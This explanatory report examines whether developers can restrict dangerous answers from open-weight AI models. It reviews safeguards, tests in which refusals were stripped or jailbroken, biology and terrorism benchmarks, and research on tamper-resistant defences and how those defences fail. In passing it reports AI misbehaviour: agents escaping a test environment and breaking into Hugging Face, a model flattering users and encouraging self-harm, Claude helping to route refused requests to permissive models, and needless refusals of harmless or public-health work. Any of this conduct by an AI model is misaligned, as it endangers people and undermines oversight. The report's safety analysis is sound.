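# Can a developer restrict the dangerous instructions that a released AI model will give?

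## What does it mean to release a model, and what can its developer still control?

An open-weight model is an AI model that anyone can download and run. Its developer has published the weights, the numbers learned in training that make up the model, and anyone who has them can run the model without an account, the developer's permission or an internet connection. Most of the famous AI products are instead hosted models, which stay on the servers of their developer or another company, and users send them questions and get answers back. Either kind may contain knowledge that would help somebody make a weapon or a poison. The developer of a hosted model has many ways to keep that knowledge from users, but most of them require running the server, so they are lost once the weights are public and other people run the model themselves.

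### Weights, training and refusals

A language model consists of a very long list of numbers and a comparatively short program that combines them with a piece of text to predict what comes next. The numbers start out random. During training, a computer compares the model's guess at the next word in a text with the actual next word, adjusts the numbers slightly to improve the guess, and repeats this over trillions of words. Nobody types facts in, so if the finished model can explain how a nerve signal travels, it learned to because the explanation helped it predict medical textbooks. That knowledge is spread across so many of the numbers that no engineer can find it in one place and delete it. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) puts the size of Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, at 2.8 trillion numbers. At one byte each, they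 would fill 2.8 terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard disk.

A model fresh from this process will continue almost any text, including dangerous text. Developers therefore train it further on a smaller, more selective set of examples, which is called fine-tuning. In refusal training, a type of fine-tuning, the examples pair requests the developer wants declined with replies that decline them, until the model also refuses similar requests. This changes how the model uses its knowledge but doesn't remove that knowledge. Anyone who has the weights can also fine-tune them on their own examples. Changing a model's weights or internal workings after release is usually called "tampering".

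*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) notes that many "open" releases leave out the training data or the full code, so outsiders can alter the model but cannot rebuild it from scratch. Journalists often call these models "open source", which overstates how open they are. Of the parts a developer can release, the weights matter most for dangerous answers.

### One dangerous question, by two routes

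Suppose somebody asks a hosted model for help producing a toxin. Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, described most of the obstacles this person would face when it launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. First, a classifier, a separate AI system that acts as a filter, checks the request. If the subject is off limits, a weaker Claude model answers instead and the user gets a notice. If the request gets past the classifier, Fable 5's refusal training may still lead it to decline. If it begins to answer, a filter can catch harmful text in the output. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes classifiers that cover both what users ask and what the model produces.

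The remaining steps are slower. Anthropic keeps all traffic on its strongest models for 30 days, partly to find attacks spread over many requests. When its investigators find abuse, they close accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes cases from December 2025 to August 2026 in which the company banned users and also passed information to authorities where it thought that appropriate, and used what it learned to strengthen its filters.

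A developer can also correct a hosted model's safeguards by loosening them. Fable 5's filter at first blocked almost all biology questions, because much biological knowledge is dual-use, meaning that it can serve both legitimate and harmful ends. Scientists have to grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine, for example. In August Anthropic rewrote the filter's rules, retrained it and cut the number of diverted biology requests by about 85%. A company can also switch a hosted model off. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from Fable 5 and its sibling Mythos 5, and Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) announced that the company had to disable both models for every customer. On 30 June, in a post that Willison (2026) quotes, Anthropic said that the government had lifted the controls and that the company would begin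 restoring access the next day.

None of these safeguards is completely reliable. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours on Fable 5 without finding a universal jailbreak, a trick that reliably gets past the safeguards, but the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief first attempt. On other Claude models, people developing conventional weapons got some of their requests past the safeguards, in part by splitting the work across many sessions.

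If the same person downloads a model and asks it the same thing, the filters on either side of the model are gone unless this person installs some. Developers can publish filters along with the weights, and an honest business may well want them. But a filter is a separate program, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) calls it trivial for anyone who has the model to disable one. The person can simply not start it. Often there is no filter to disable, because open-weight models frequently come as bare files, according to a joint Microsoft and NVIDIA paper described in Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026).

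The trained refusal is the only one of these obstacles that remains after release, because it is part of the weights. It is weaker on a private machine than on a server. A user can rephrase the question as often as they like, or try to train the refusal away, which experiments have shown to be possible in many models. The developer cannot see the conversations or close the user's account. Licence terms that forbid misuse are hard to enforce. Meta's licence prohibited military use, but Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that its models were used for Chinese military purposes.

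A developer that releases a model's weights also loses most of its ability to correct the model later. Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI models. After an update to the hosted GPT-4o in April 2025, outside evaluators found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b has more than 3 million downloads a month from Hugging Face, the main public repository for such models. If it had shown the same fault, OpenAI could have published a repaired version and taken the old one down, but existing copies would have kept working, and the repair would have reached only the people who chose to install it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) describes release as one-directional, because a developer can open a closed model at any time but can never close it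 again.

The hardware needed to run the largest open-weight models limits their misuse for a while. Many people use these models through hosting companies, which can filter content and ban users much as Anthropic does. Running or fine-tuning one privately takes considerable computing power and expertise, so Tse and colleagues expect misuse of the largest models to come mainly from well-resourced groups. This barrier weakens as smaller models improve. In August 2025, the research group Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card performed as well as the best models had a year or less earlier (*Open-weight models*).

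### Why release weights at all?

Many users are drawn to released models because no one supervises their use. A hospital that runs a model on its own machines does not need to send patient records to anyone, and the model keeps working when the internet connection fails. Researchers who study how a model arrives at its answers often need to examine its weights and internal activity, and no hosted service gives them full access to these. Casper and colleagues credit the release of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model, with making independent safety research possible on a system close to the best of its time.

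Released models also compete with hosted ones. The bank Revolut moved 2,000 engineers from American hosted models to Chinese open-weight ones, and its coding costs fell by 90%, according to Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?*. The article also reports that in the summer of 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face used open models in its defence. One software executive said it did so because it could not get access to sufficiently capable frontier models.

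Released models also serve uses too small or too local to interest a large company. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) mentions a broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand that builds speech models for te reo Māori, and East African farmers who photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis from a model on the phone, without a signal. Mozilla campaigns for openness, and Z.ai, which co-wrote the framework by Tse and colleagues, publishes open-weight models. Özcan and colleagues, who are warier of release, also expect economic benefits but found few studies that measure them. It is easier to give examples of the benefits than to measure their total, but a developer that keeps its weights private does give them up.

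### What a restriction could still achieve

A developer that wants to limit dangerous answers can work on what the model is willing to say, what it knows, or who can get it. Anthropic's products show that access can differ even when knowledge is the same. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 will do hacking work that Fable 5's filters divert, and Anthropic offers it only to approved organisations. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* continues this arrangement for the current version. The two products differ only in their filters and in the vetting of their users. If Anthropic had published the weights, there would be a single model that anyone could download.

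Training a model to refuse dangerous requests changes its weights, which users can alter once they are released. Limiting what the model knows is more promising. A developer can use data filtering, removing hazardous texts from the training data so that the model never learns them, or attempt unlearning, which is further training meant to remove what the model already knows. Like refusal training, the resulting gap in knowledge is part of the released model, but anyone who wants to fill it has to find the missing material and train the model on it. The drawback is that legitimate users, such as virologists, lose the knowledge too. Before releasing the weights, the developer can also offer the model on its own servers, watch how people use it, and then decide when to publish the weights, if at all.

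Casper and colleagues hold that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any model's safeguards, so the practical aim is to make tampering "sufficiently onerous". A safeguard's tamper resistance is how much effort someone with the model's weights needs to undo it. The circumvention cost is the money, skill or time an attacker needs to recover the suppressed ability. A restriction is meaningful if it raises this cost enough to stop some people who would otherwise have succeeded.

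That is close to Anthropic's aim for its hosted model, which is to make jailbreaks slow and difficult enough that the company can detect and stop them before anyone uses them at scale. But nobody is monitoring a model on a private machine, so the delay alone has to stop the person. The work of removing the safeguards may also need to be done only once. Tse and colleagues observe that whoever strips them from a model can pass the altered copy on, and the people who receive it have nothing left to overcome. A safeguard that takes an expert a month to remove may therefore stop very few people if the expert then publishes the result.

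Whether stopping some people matters depends on how much the model would have helped them. Uplift is how much using a model increases a person's chance of completing a harmful task. An answer can sound alarming but give almost no uplift if the person could have found the same information in a library or would have failed at a later step anyway.

Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds to what already exists from other models, books and the internet. A model may give a novice real uplift and still add little marginal risk if an equally capable model is already free to download.

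### How capable open-weight models are at the end of 2026

The best open-weight models, which are free to download, are now very capable. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) identifies when a publicly available hosted model first matched each open-weight model's score on a general index of ability. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 337 points, a score that a hosted model had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, had 323 points and was 177 days behind. The leading hosted model, Claude Fable 5.2, had 368. Developers may have reached these scores even earlier with models they have not made public.

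Other measurements give a similar or somewhat longer lag. Epoch AI estimated an average of four months for the first part of 2026. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 tests, found a lag of 4 to 6 months on tests with public questions but 8 to 10 on tests with secret questions, possibly because open-weight developers tune their models to the public tests. Evaluators have tracked the lag more closely for hacking than for any other dangerous skill. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measured a hacking lag of 4 to 7 months for a model released in June 2026, down from 6 to 10 for earlier models. In October, Epoch AI found a hacking lag of 6 to 7 months.

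None of these is a measurement of help with biological or chemical weapons, and a general index is a rough guide to any one field. Still, Kimi K3.1 Pro now scores higher on Raschka's index than Fable 5. Anthropic judged that Fable 5 could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon, so it launched the model with nearly all biology questions blocked.

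## What have released models told people who asked for dangerous instructions?

Released models have answered questions about biological weapons, nerve agents, explosives and poisons, most readily after someone had removed their refusals. Journalists, security companies and research groups published many such tests in 2025 and 2026. An answer alone does not make anyone dangerous, though, and the reports differ in how much more than that they establish. Six questions help in reading them:

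1. Did the model answer? A reply that offers only generalities gives the asker nothing to work with.
2. Was the answer correct? Language models write false instructions as fluently as true ones.
3. Was it complete? One missing step can make the rest useless.
4. Could a novice follow it? Written laboratory procedures usually assume skills that people learn by practice.
5. Did it add to what a search gives? Libraries and websites already contain much of this material.
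6. Would the person then succeed? They would still need materials, equipment and time, and would have to avoid getting caught.

Anyone with a computer can check whether a model answers, but checking whether the answer is correct takes an expert. Finding out whether people would succeed in following the instructions takes experiments with volunteers. Most of the reports don't include such experiments, and some don't assess whether the answers are correct either.

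### Models whose refusals someone has removed

In May 2026 the Financial Times and Alice, a company that sells AI safety testing, tested altered models. The newspaper removed the refusals from Meta's Llama 3.3 in under ten minutes without special hardware, according to *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*, The Irish Times' reprint of the story. The altered model answered questions that the original had declined, including one about the lethal dose of a poison. An altered version of Google's Gemma 3 answered a question about releasing a toxic gas in a crowded room and wrote code to steal credit card details. Meta declined to comment, and Google replied that all open models face this problem and that it tests its own before release.

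The story shows that the models answered, but it doesn't mention any expert checking their answers. Toxicology references print lethal doses, so even a correct figure adds almost nothing to what a search would find. Advice on releasing a gas could matter more, but only to someone who already had the gas.

Alice had run a more systematic test a month earlier, described in *Okay, Here is How to Build a Bomb* (Orr, 2026). The company altered six models and gave each of them 110 requests about biological and chemical weapons, violent extremism, malware, phishing and child exploitation. The original models consistently refused, but the altered ones answered between 96% and 100% of the requests, because the alteration removes only the trained refusal. Nvidia's Nemotron went from refusing every request to answering every one. Orr, a co-founder of Alice, concludes that any teenager can now get detailed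 instructions for making drugs and bombs. The figures support a narrower conclusion, that good refusal training did not protect these models against alteration, because the test counted answers whether or not the instructions in them were correct.

In October 2026 Tech Against Terrorism, a British non-profit, published the results of the largest test of this kind. It had asked 162 models 627 questions that somebody planning an attack might ask. Of the 134 models it ranked, only two passed, both from Anthropic, according to LBC's *'Nazi coach on call'*. Entrevue's *Terrorism* reports that all thirteen altered models in the study failed. Llama 3.1 8B, one of Meta's smaller models, scored 97 out of 100 in its original form and about 3 after it was altered.

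According to CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations*, a model fails this test if it scores below 90 or gives even one complete, specific answer about a mass-casualty subject. Of the ranked models, 81 gave at least one such answer, though for some of them this may have been a rare lapse. The grading covers completeness as well as willingness, so it goes further than Alice's count. But Tech Against Terrorism cautions that the test measures whether a model provides what someone asked for, not whether a person could act on it. The organisation's *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* used stronger language about an earlier pilot study of 27 models, saying that about a third of responses gave an attacker "usable uplift". However, the researchers had graded texts and had not measured whether anyone became more likely to carry out an attack.

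The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test*, a commentary on the pilot, argues that developers can test and improve refusals from one release to the next, so it is fair to hold them responsible for the results. That works well for hosted models, but a good score for an open-weight model applies only to unaltered copies.

Altered copies are common. *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, a story by the American broadcaster NPR on WXXI News, counted over 6,000 on Hugging Face in 2026, up from about 600 in 2024. Other counts are higher because they include more kinds of model. *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, a preprint from September 2025, examined 8,608 repositories. In September 2026, Tech Against Terrorism found more than 29,000 repositories that advertised models as uncensored or without safeguards. The developer of one tool for altering models told the Financial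 Times that people had downloaded its products 13 million times.

Nobody knows what most of these people do with the models. NPR found users who generate pornography, a member of a cybercrime forum who wanted help with scam calls, and someone in a chat room sympathetic to Islamic State who claimed to have researched explosives for an attack on a named building. NPR's sources also mentioned police who simulate attacks and security researchers whose work ordinary models refuse to help with. Tech Against Terrorism found one clear case of extremist use, in which a self-described Nazi had altered a model, given it a persona and sold access for $14.88, a price that combines two neo-Nazi code numbers. It found no other evidence that terrorists or extremist groups were using the models it tested.

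One report tries to judge the quality of the answers. By late August 2026, the research group Crimson Flare had examined altered models that run offline on ordinary computers. Some gave only general or useless information, but others gave enough detail for the group to call the models' spread a serious threat to national security, according to A1.ro's *Cum ar putea AI să ajute teroriștii*, a Romanian summary of the Daily Mail's coverage. The Hungarian news site Origo, also following the Daily Mail, reports that Crimson Flare considers the general risk of a chemical or biological attack very low because such weapons are technically hard to make. Neither account explains how the group decided which answers were useful, and a detailed answer can still be wrong.

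### Models as their developers released them

Many open-weight models answer dangerous questions even when nobody has modified them. In 2025 the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American organisation that fights antisemitism, tested 17 of them. Israel National News' *Open-source AI models easily manipulated to generate antisemitic content* reports that the ADL classed 68% of the answers about untraceable guns and silencers as harmful. When testers asked for the addresses of synagogues in Dayton, Ohio, and of nearby gun shops, it classed 44% of the responses as dangerous. That combination is alarming, but any map service would supply the same addresses, so the request tests whether a model recognises a threat and shows little about how much its answer would help an attacker.

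The most careful comparison of released and hosted models is *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026), which tested 52 models from ten developers on 542 biology questions. Fifteen specialists with doctorates wrote the questions by hand, and each question passed three rounds of expert review. Of the questions, 249 concern the most dangerous knowledge, such as how to obtain live high-risk pathogens, which the researchers want models to withhold from the public. Another 149 concern dual-use research that a model should discuss only with verified scientists. The remaining 144 are harmless, although some are close to dangerous subjects, and a model should answer all of them.

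The researchers asked each model each question ten times, in a single message with no attempt to trick it. If the developer's filter blocked the exchange, they recorded a refusal. Otherwise, three small AI models voted on whether the reply contained the specific thing the question asked for. If it did, it counted as an answer, even if it came with warnings. A reply with only general background counted as a refusal. Each model's two scores are the share of the 398 dangerous questions it refused and the share of the 144 harmless ones it answered. The second score is needed to detect needless refusals, since a model that refused everything would get a perfect score on the first.

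| Model | Access | Dangerous questions refused | Harmless questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | hosted | 96.4% | 76.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | hosted | 95.5% | 78.7% |
| Grok 4.20 (May) | hosted | 80.2% | 95–98% |
| gpt-oss-120b | open-weight | 47.1% | 98–100% |
| gpt-oss-20b | open-weight | 37.1% | 98–100% |
| GLM 5.2 | open-weight | 33.4% | 98–100% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | open-weight | 5.6% | 98–100% |

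The best open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, refused fewer than half of the dangerous questions, and the best hosted model refused nearly all of them. But Google's Gemini 2.5 models, which are also hosted, refused only about one in ten, and Anthropic's older hosted model, Claude Sonnet 4, refused 28%. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was among the highest scorers, also refused nearly a quarter of the harmless questions, mostly those closest to dangerous subjects.

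Some of the gap comes from filters that run outside the model. When Marshall and colleagues repeated the test on four hosted models in July, Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusals of dangerous questions had risen from 45.5% to 73.5%, because Google had begun to block requests before the model answered them. Its score on harmless questions barely changed. Over the same weeks, GPT-5.5's refusals of dangerous questions fell from 67% to 52% and Grok 4.20's fell from 80% to 68%. A hosted model's safeguards can evidently weaken as quickly as they improve, and users may not notice.

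For someone who wants an answer, the most permissive model matters more than the average. DeepSeek-V3.1 answered 379 of the 398 dangerous questions, and adding five more models raised the total only to 388. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, a summary by the organisation that built the test, concludes that strict hosted models offer little practical protection while capable, permissive open-weight models are freely available. That conclusion depends on the permissive models giving good answers, which BioTIER does not measure. For example, OpenAI removed dangerous material from the training data of its gpt-oss models. If such a model answers a dangerous question wrongly because it never learned the subject, BioTIER still records a failure to refuse. Marshall and colleagues therefore treat their scores as an upper limit on the information a person could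 get, and plan to grade the quality of answers next.

BioTIER seems to conflict with Tech Against Terrorism's finding that unaltered open-weight models score about as well as hosted ones. The wording of the questions probably explains much of the difference. Some of Tech Against Terrorism's prompts begin by declaring that the user is a terrorist, which is an easy cue to train a model to refuse. BioTIER's questions vary in tone, and many resemble ordinary queries from a student or scientist. Tech Against Terrorism saw the same effect among the best-known commercial models, which gave usable answers 1.9% of the time to a declared terrorist and 16.9% of the time to someone who claimed to be a researcher.

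BioTIER's testers asked directly, but others have tried to trick open-weight models. In July 2026 Mindgard, a British security company, got two of Moonshot's Kimi models, K2.6 and K3 Swarm, to discuss biological weapons and assassinations. 24 Chasa's *Китайски AI модел е дал инструкции за биологични оръжия и убийства*, a Bulgarian account of the BBC's reporting, says that Mindgard told Moonshot about the weakness on 27 July, sent more information about a week later and published its findings on 12 September. It adds that Moonshot asked for further details only after the BBC had contacted the company. Moonshot welcomed independent evaluation and said its models usually refuse such requests in internal tests. *פרצת אבטחה מסוכנת*, a report by the Israeli news site Ynet, says Moonshot did not dispute the findings but criticised Mindgard for making them public.

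Mindgard's founder, Peter Garraghan, said that once the trick had worked, the model would take on any task and even propose further malicious ones. But the company did not establish whether the answers would work in practice, so the case shows only that the models answered. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) found that attackers with little skill got past DeepSeek-V4-Pro's refusals at least 98% of the time, but this too shows only that the model answered.

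### Hosted models

Hosted models have also given dangerous answers. *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons* (Pearl, 2026) summarises a July 2026 Wall Street Journal report that hundreds of ChatGPT users had asked about poisons and biological weapons in the summer of 2025. Most of the questions concerned poisons. ChatGPT gave instructions at the level of a high school student, and specialists in biology and terrorism who later reviewed the exchanges judged some of the answers "deadly accurate". OpenAI banned the users but did not notify the authorities. The company told the newspaper that it refers such cases to the police when it sees a credible danger.

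This account covers more of the six questions than any of the press tests of released models. Real users asked the questions, the model answered, experts found some of the answers correct, and the instructions were apparently simple enough for a beginner. The account does not show how much the answers added to what a search would have found, or whether anyone made a poison. Its sources are unnamed people familiar with the matter. The evidence existed only because OpenAI had kept the conversations and could show them to specialists.

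Hosted models are not a perfectly safe alternative to open-weight models, as deliberate tests regularly find weaknesses in them. *OpenAI Models Caught Handing Out Weapons Instructions* (Abdullahi, 2025) reports that in October 2025 NBC News tricked several OpenAI models into giving instructions for explosives and for chemical and biological weapons. The Next Web's *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* reports that researchers at the technology company Cisco got information about biological weapons out of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five exchanges. It also mentions that Claude blocked researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention during a hantavirus outbreak. AISI has found major gaps in every leading model it has examined, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

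In September 2026 Anthropic published five cases of working scientists who had used Claude for research that could support biological weapons. The company knew of no earlier disclosure of this kind by a private firm. It withheld the scientists' names and countries and did not allege that they intended harm. Because the cases involve only scientists, they do not show whether a novice could follow a model's instructions.

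In two of the cases, researchers in state-supported programmes used Claude to catalogue or redesign toxins, mostly for what they said were medical purposes. One of them told Claude to keep the identities of the substances vague in progress reports. Anthropic's filter let most of this work through because the company designed it to keep novices away from known weapons, which doesn't cover a new compound that could become either a painkiller or a poison. In a third case, a reseller's customer had Claude Opus 5 draft a whole grant application in about an hour, for research on the family of viruses that includes smallpox. The proposal aimed to weaken a virus, and the filter did not block it.

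The bird flu case comes closest to an estimate of how much a model helped. A researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks while planning experiments on how the virus adapts to mammals. Filters on Anthropic's stronger models limited this work to two weaker ones, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, which are also the Claude models that refused the fewest dangerous questions in BioTIER. Anthropic read the exchanges and judged that Claude had mostly provided clerical help with data analysis and study design. This is the company's own judgement, and it concerns a trained scientist who already had a laboratory. Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity linked to adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science.

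The remaining case bears most directly on released models. In May 2026 Anthropic's filter blocked a request for help with a grant application for research to make the chikungunya virus more transmissible and better at evading immunity. The research appeared to be civilian, but it was to take place at a military institute. Investigators traced the request to a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic does not offer Claude. The platform disguised its users' locations, and its developers had set it up to use a competitor's model for requests Claude would refuse. Anthropic banned the accounts and worked with partners to take down the relay networks, but the operator returned within days.

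The developers then changed the platform so that biology questions went to more permissive models from the start. When they tested the new version, they counted any sensitive question that reached Claude as a failure. Claude wrote much of the code, which the developers had presented as a fix for excessive refusals. Anthropic does not name the other models, or say who made them or whether their weights are public. If the platform ran an open-weight model on its own machines, no AI company's investigators could see its answers to the questions Claude had refused.

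## Can a model's refusals survive once users can alter it?

Trained refusals are the only safeguard that users receive with a model's weights, and they rarely survive retraining. Since 2024, researchers have tried to build more durable safeguards, often by targeting the knowledge that the model is trained not to share. Several looked strong in their inventors' tests but proved much weaker when other people tested them.

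### Why refusals come off easily

Refusal training changes a model's replies but leaves its knowledge in place. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, describe this in terms of representations, the long lists of numbers that each layer of a model passes to the next. As the model reads and writes, these lists hold the information it is using at each moment. Refusal training steers dangerous requests towards representations that produce a refusal. The representations that would produce the dangerous answer still exist, and the model can reach them if something bypasses the refusal.

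Anyone who holds the weights can remove a model's refusals at very little cost. Users can also weaken them by accident. Suppose a clinic fine-tunes a model on its own letters so that it writes better ones. Nothing in those letters rewards the model for refusing dangerous requests, and the training adjusts the same weights that produce the refusals, so they may fade. Tse and colleagues list this among the accident risks of open release, because harmless and widely used datasets have had this effect. The developer's safety tests apply to the model as released, so the clinic would have to test its own copy again to know how it behaves.

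### Safeguards that go deeper than the refusal

If the problem is that the model still has the dangerous knowledge, developers can try to remove it. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for doing this, called unlearning, and a test of whether it worked. The test has 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security, and cost more than $200,000 to develop. The questions cover expert knowledge that is close to the dangerous kind, so that publishing them would not help an attacker. With four options per question, a model that knows nothing scores about 25%.

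The unlearning method trains the model to push its representations of hazardous texts in an arbitrary direction while staying close to its original state on ordinary texts. Li and colleagues reported that scores on the hazardous questions fell sharply while general ability mostly survived. Neither trick prompts nor attempts to read the hazardous knowledge from the model's representations recovered it. But the team proposed the method for hosted models, where the company keeps the weights and attackers have to work mainly through prompts.

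Zou and colleagues instead targeted the moment when a model begins to write a harmful answer. Their method, circuit breaking, also uses one set of harmful texts and one of ordinary texts. Training changes the model's representations of the harmful texts until they point in directions unrelated to the original model's, while keeping its representations of the ordinary texts as close to the original's as possible. When the resulting model starts on a dangerous answer, it tends to drift into nonsense or a refusal, however the user got it to start. In the first tests, a small Llama model's rate of compliance with harmful requests fell from 38.1% to 3.8%, averaged over nine kinds of attack and a test with no attack, and its conversation score barely changed. But most of the attacks were trick prompts, and none retrained the weights.

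Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, took on retraining directly. Their method, TAR (short for Tampering Attack Resistance), begins with an unlearning safeguard and then rehearses attacks on it. In each of 750 rounds, the computer plays the attacker and fine-tunes the model for 64 steps, a step being one adjustment of the weights. It then measures how well the attack worked and changes the starting weights so that similar attacks will work less well. Over all the rounds, the training tries to make this sum as small as possible:

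*a* × (hazard loss after a simulated attack) + *b* × (loss on ordinary text)

The hazard loss is low when the attacked model can still only guess at hazardous material. The loss on ordinary text is low when the model handles everything else as it did before. The numbers *a* and *b* control the balance between the two aims, and for biology the researchers set *a* to four times *b*.

They then attacked the finished model with 26 variants of fine-tuning, most of them 500 steps long, and put other safeguards through the same tests. These are the biology results for Llama 3 8B, a model made of 8 billion numbers:

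| Safeguard | General questions, before tampering | Hazardous biology, before tampering | Hazardous biology, average after tampering |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.3% | 70.5% | 70.5% |
| Unlearning (Li and colleagues) | 65.8% | 31.2% | 64.9% |
| TAR | 54.7% | 28.1% | 35.2% |

Unlearning hid the knowledge from people who used the model as released, but retraining restored nearly all of it. TAR resisted retraining far better but lowered the model's score on general questions by almost 13 points.

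TAR was much less effective at protecting refusals. After tampering, a model with TAR-protected refusals still gave harmful answers in 63.9% of attempts to extract them, compared with 72.5% for a model with ordinary refusal training. The figure for the model with circuit breakers was 84.8%, so its resistance to trick prompts did not predict its resistance to retraining.

### How tests can flatter a safeguard

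A few months later, in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) repeated the inventors' own tests on TAR and on another safeguard, representation noising. Domenic Rosati and colleagues had developed representation noising, which trains a model until its representations of harmful questions resemble random noise. They had reported that the model still refused more than 90% of harmful questions after retraining on up to 10,000 harmful examples.

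Those tests had always presented the training examples in the same order, so each attack could have only one outcome. Qi and colleagues shuffled the examples and ran every attack five times. The published results fell within the range they found, but at some settings the worst of the five runs left the protected model about as harmful as an unprotected one. TAR had the same weakness. Its inventors had reported that two of three attacks failed completely and the third partly succeeded, but each of the three pushed the score on hazardous biology above 60% in at least one of five runs. Real attackers can also repeat an attack until one run succeeds.

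Another weakness was hidden by averaging, because by this time TAR's inventors were reporting a mean over 28 attacks. Their own results showed that one type of fine-tuning largely defeated the safeguard, but it accounted for only two of the 28 attacks and hardly affected the mean. Those two failures matter more than the other 26 results to somebody deciding whether to release a model, because an attacker will choose whatever works.

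The first public version of TAR revealed some hazardous knowledge without any retraining. It scored near chance on hazardous questions in their usual bare format, but above 45% when Qi and colleagues put the same questions in the model's normal chat format and read its full replies. TAR's inventors found that the data meant to preserve the model's other abilities mistakenly included biology texts, and they released a corrected version without this problem. The corrected version often produced gibberish when asked harmless biology questions such as "What is microbiology?". It scored 4.8% on a standard set of maths problems, compared with 74.4% for the original model. It also answered other kinds of harmful request more often, with the rate on one test rising from 4.3% to 18.8%, possibly because the new training had weakened the earlier refusals.

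The most damaging result for unlearning came from retraining on material with no hazardous content. Both safeguards largely failed, and the abilities they were supposed to have removed came back. A model can't relearn virology from texts that don't contain any, so the knowledge must still have been in the model.

Qi and colleagues suspected that TAR had worked mainly by making the first few steps of an attack so unstable that they wrecked the model. Tamirisa and colleagues had seen a similar problem while developing TAR. When they rewarded the model for making the attacker's training go badly, it learned to cause a burst of errors at the start, after which the attack recovered. They changed the hazard loss to prevent this, but apparently did not fully succeed.

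Defenses in this field often prove weaker in later tests than in first reports. Casper and colleagues note that the inventors of a defense often report that it withstands thousands or tens of thousands of steps or examples of hostile fine-tuning, while the most that outside testers have confirmed is around several hundred steps. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) gives the same figure for tamper-resistant unlearning.

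Qi and colleagues still think that such safeguards may make attacks harder in some cases. They ask for narrower claims and point to how testers rate safes. A safe with a TL-15 rating has withstood an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes. The buyer knows what the rating covers and can decide whether 15 minutes is enough. A developer or regulator learns much less from a claim that a model is "tamper-resistant".

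In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) later proved that two models can give exactly the same answers and contain the same information, yet relearn a subject at very different speeds. A measurement of what a model knows on release day, however thorough, therefore cannot by itself guarantee that an attacker will need a long time to restore the missing knowledge. The researchers raise the same doubt about models whose developers filtered the training data. Their proof doesn't rule out durable safeguards, but evidence for one has to include how the model behaves under attack.

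### TamperBench

Until recently, safeguards were hard to compare because each team chose its own attacks and its own measure of success. *TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families against the same nine kinds of tampering. Two imitate well-meant fine-tuning, and the other seven are hostile. The models had between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters, and five were versions of Llama 3 8B with added defences, including TAR and circuit breakers. For each model and kind of tampering, the researchers ran an automated search of 40 combinations of settings to find the most harmful result.

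An AI grader scored the altered model's answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, according to whether they complied and how specific and convincing they were. The researchers also tested each model's general knowledge and reasoning before and after the tampering, and counted only attempts in which that score fell by 10% or less. Without this limit the harm scores would be misleading, because a badly damaged model may agree to every request but be much less useful to an attacker. When the search maximised harm regardless of the damage to general ability, one Qwen model's general score dropped from 59% to 18%.

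All 21 models had worst-case harm scores above 0.74. The undefended models with 7 or 8 billion parameters reached 0.86 to 0.90. TAR lowered the worst-case score by 0.12 compared with the same model undefended, but the TAR model scored only about 18% on the general test before any tampering, against about 45% for the undefended one. Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences themselves to each of three models, and none of the defences withstood the full-strength attacks without a heavy loss of ability.

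The defences did better when the attack was weaker. In one experiment with short retraining on almost entirely harmless data, a defence called Booster cut one Qwen model's harm score from 0.56 to 0.07 once the researchers had tuned it. It did much less for a Llama model. Another defence, related to circuit breaking, reduced the average harm score after well-meant fine-tuning from 0.35 to 0.26. Safeguards like these might help the clinic that weakens its model by accident, but they would not stop someone deliberately removing the refusals.

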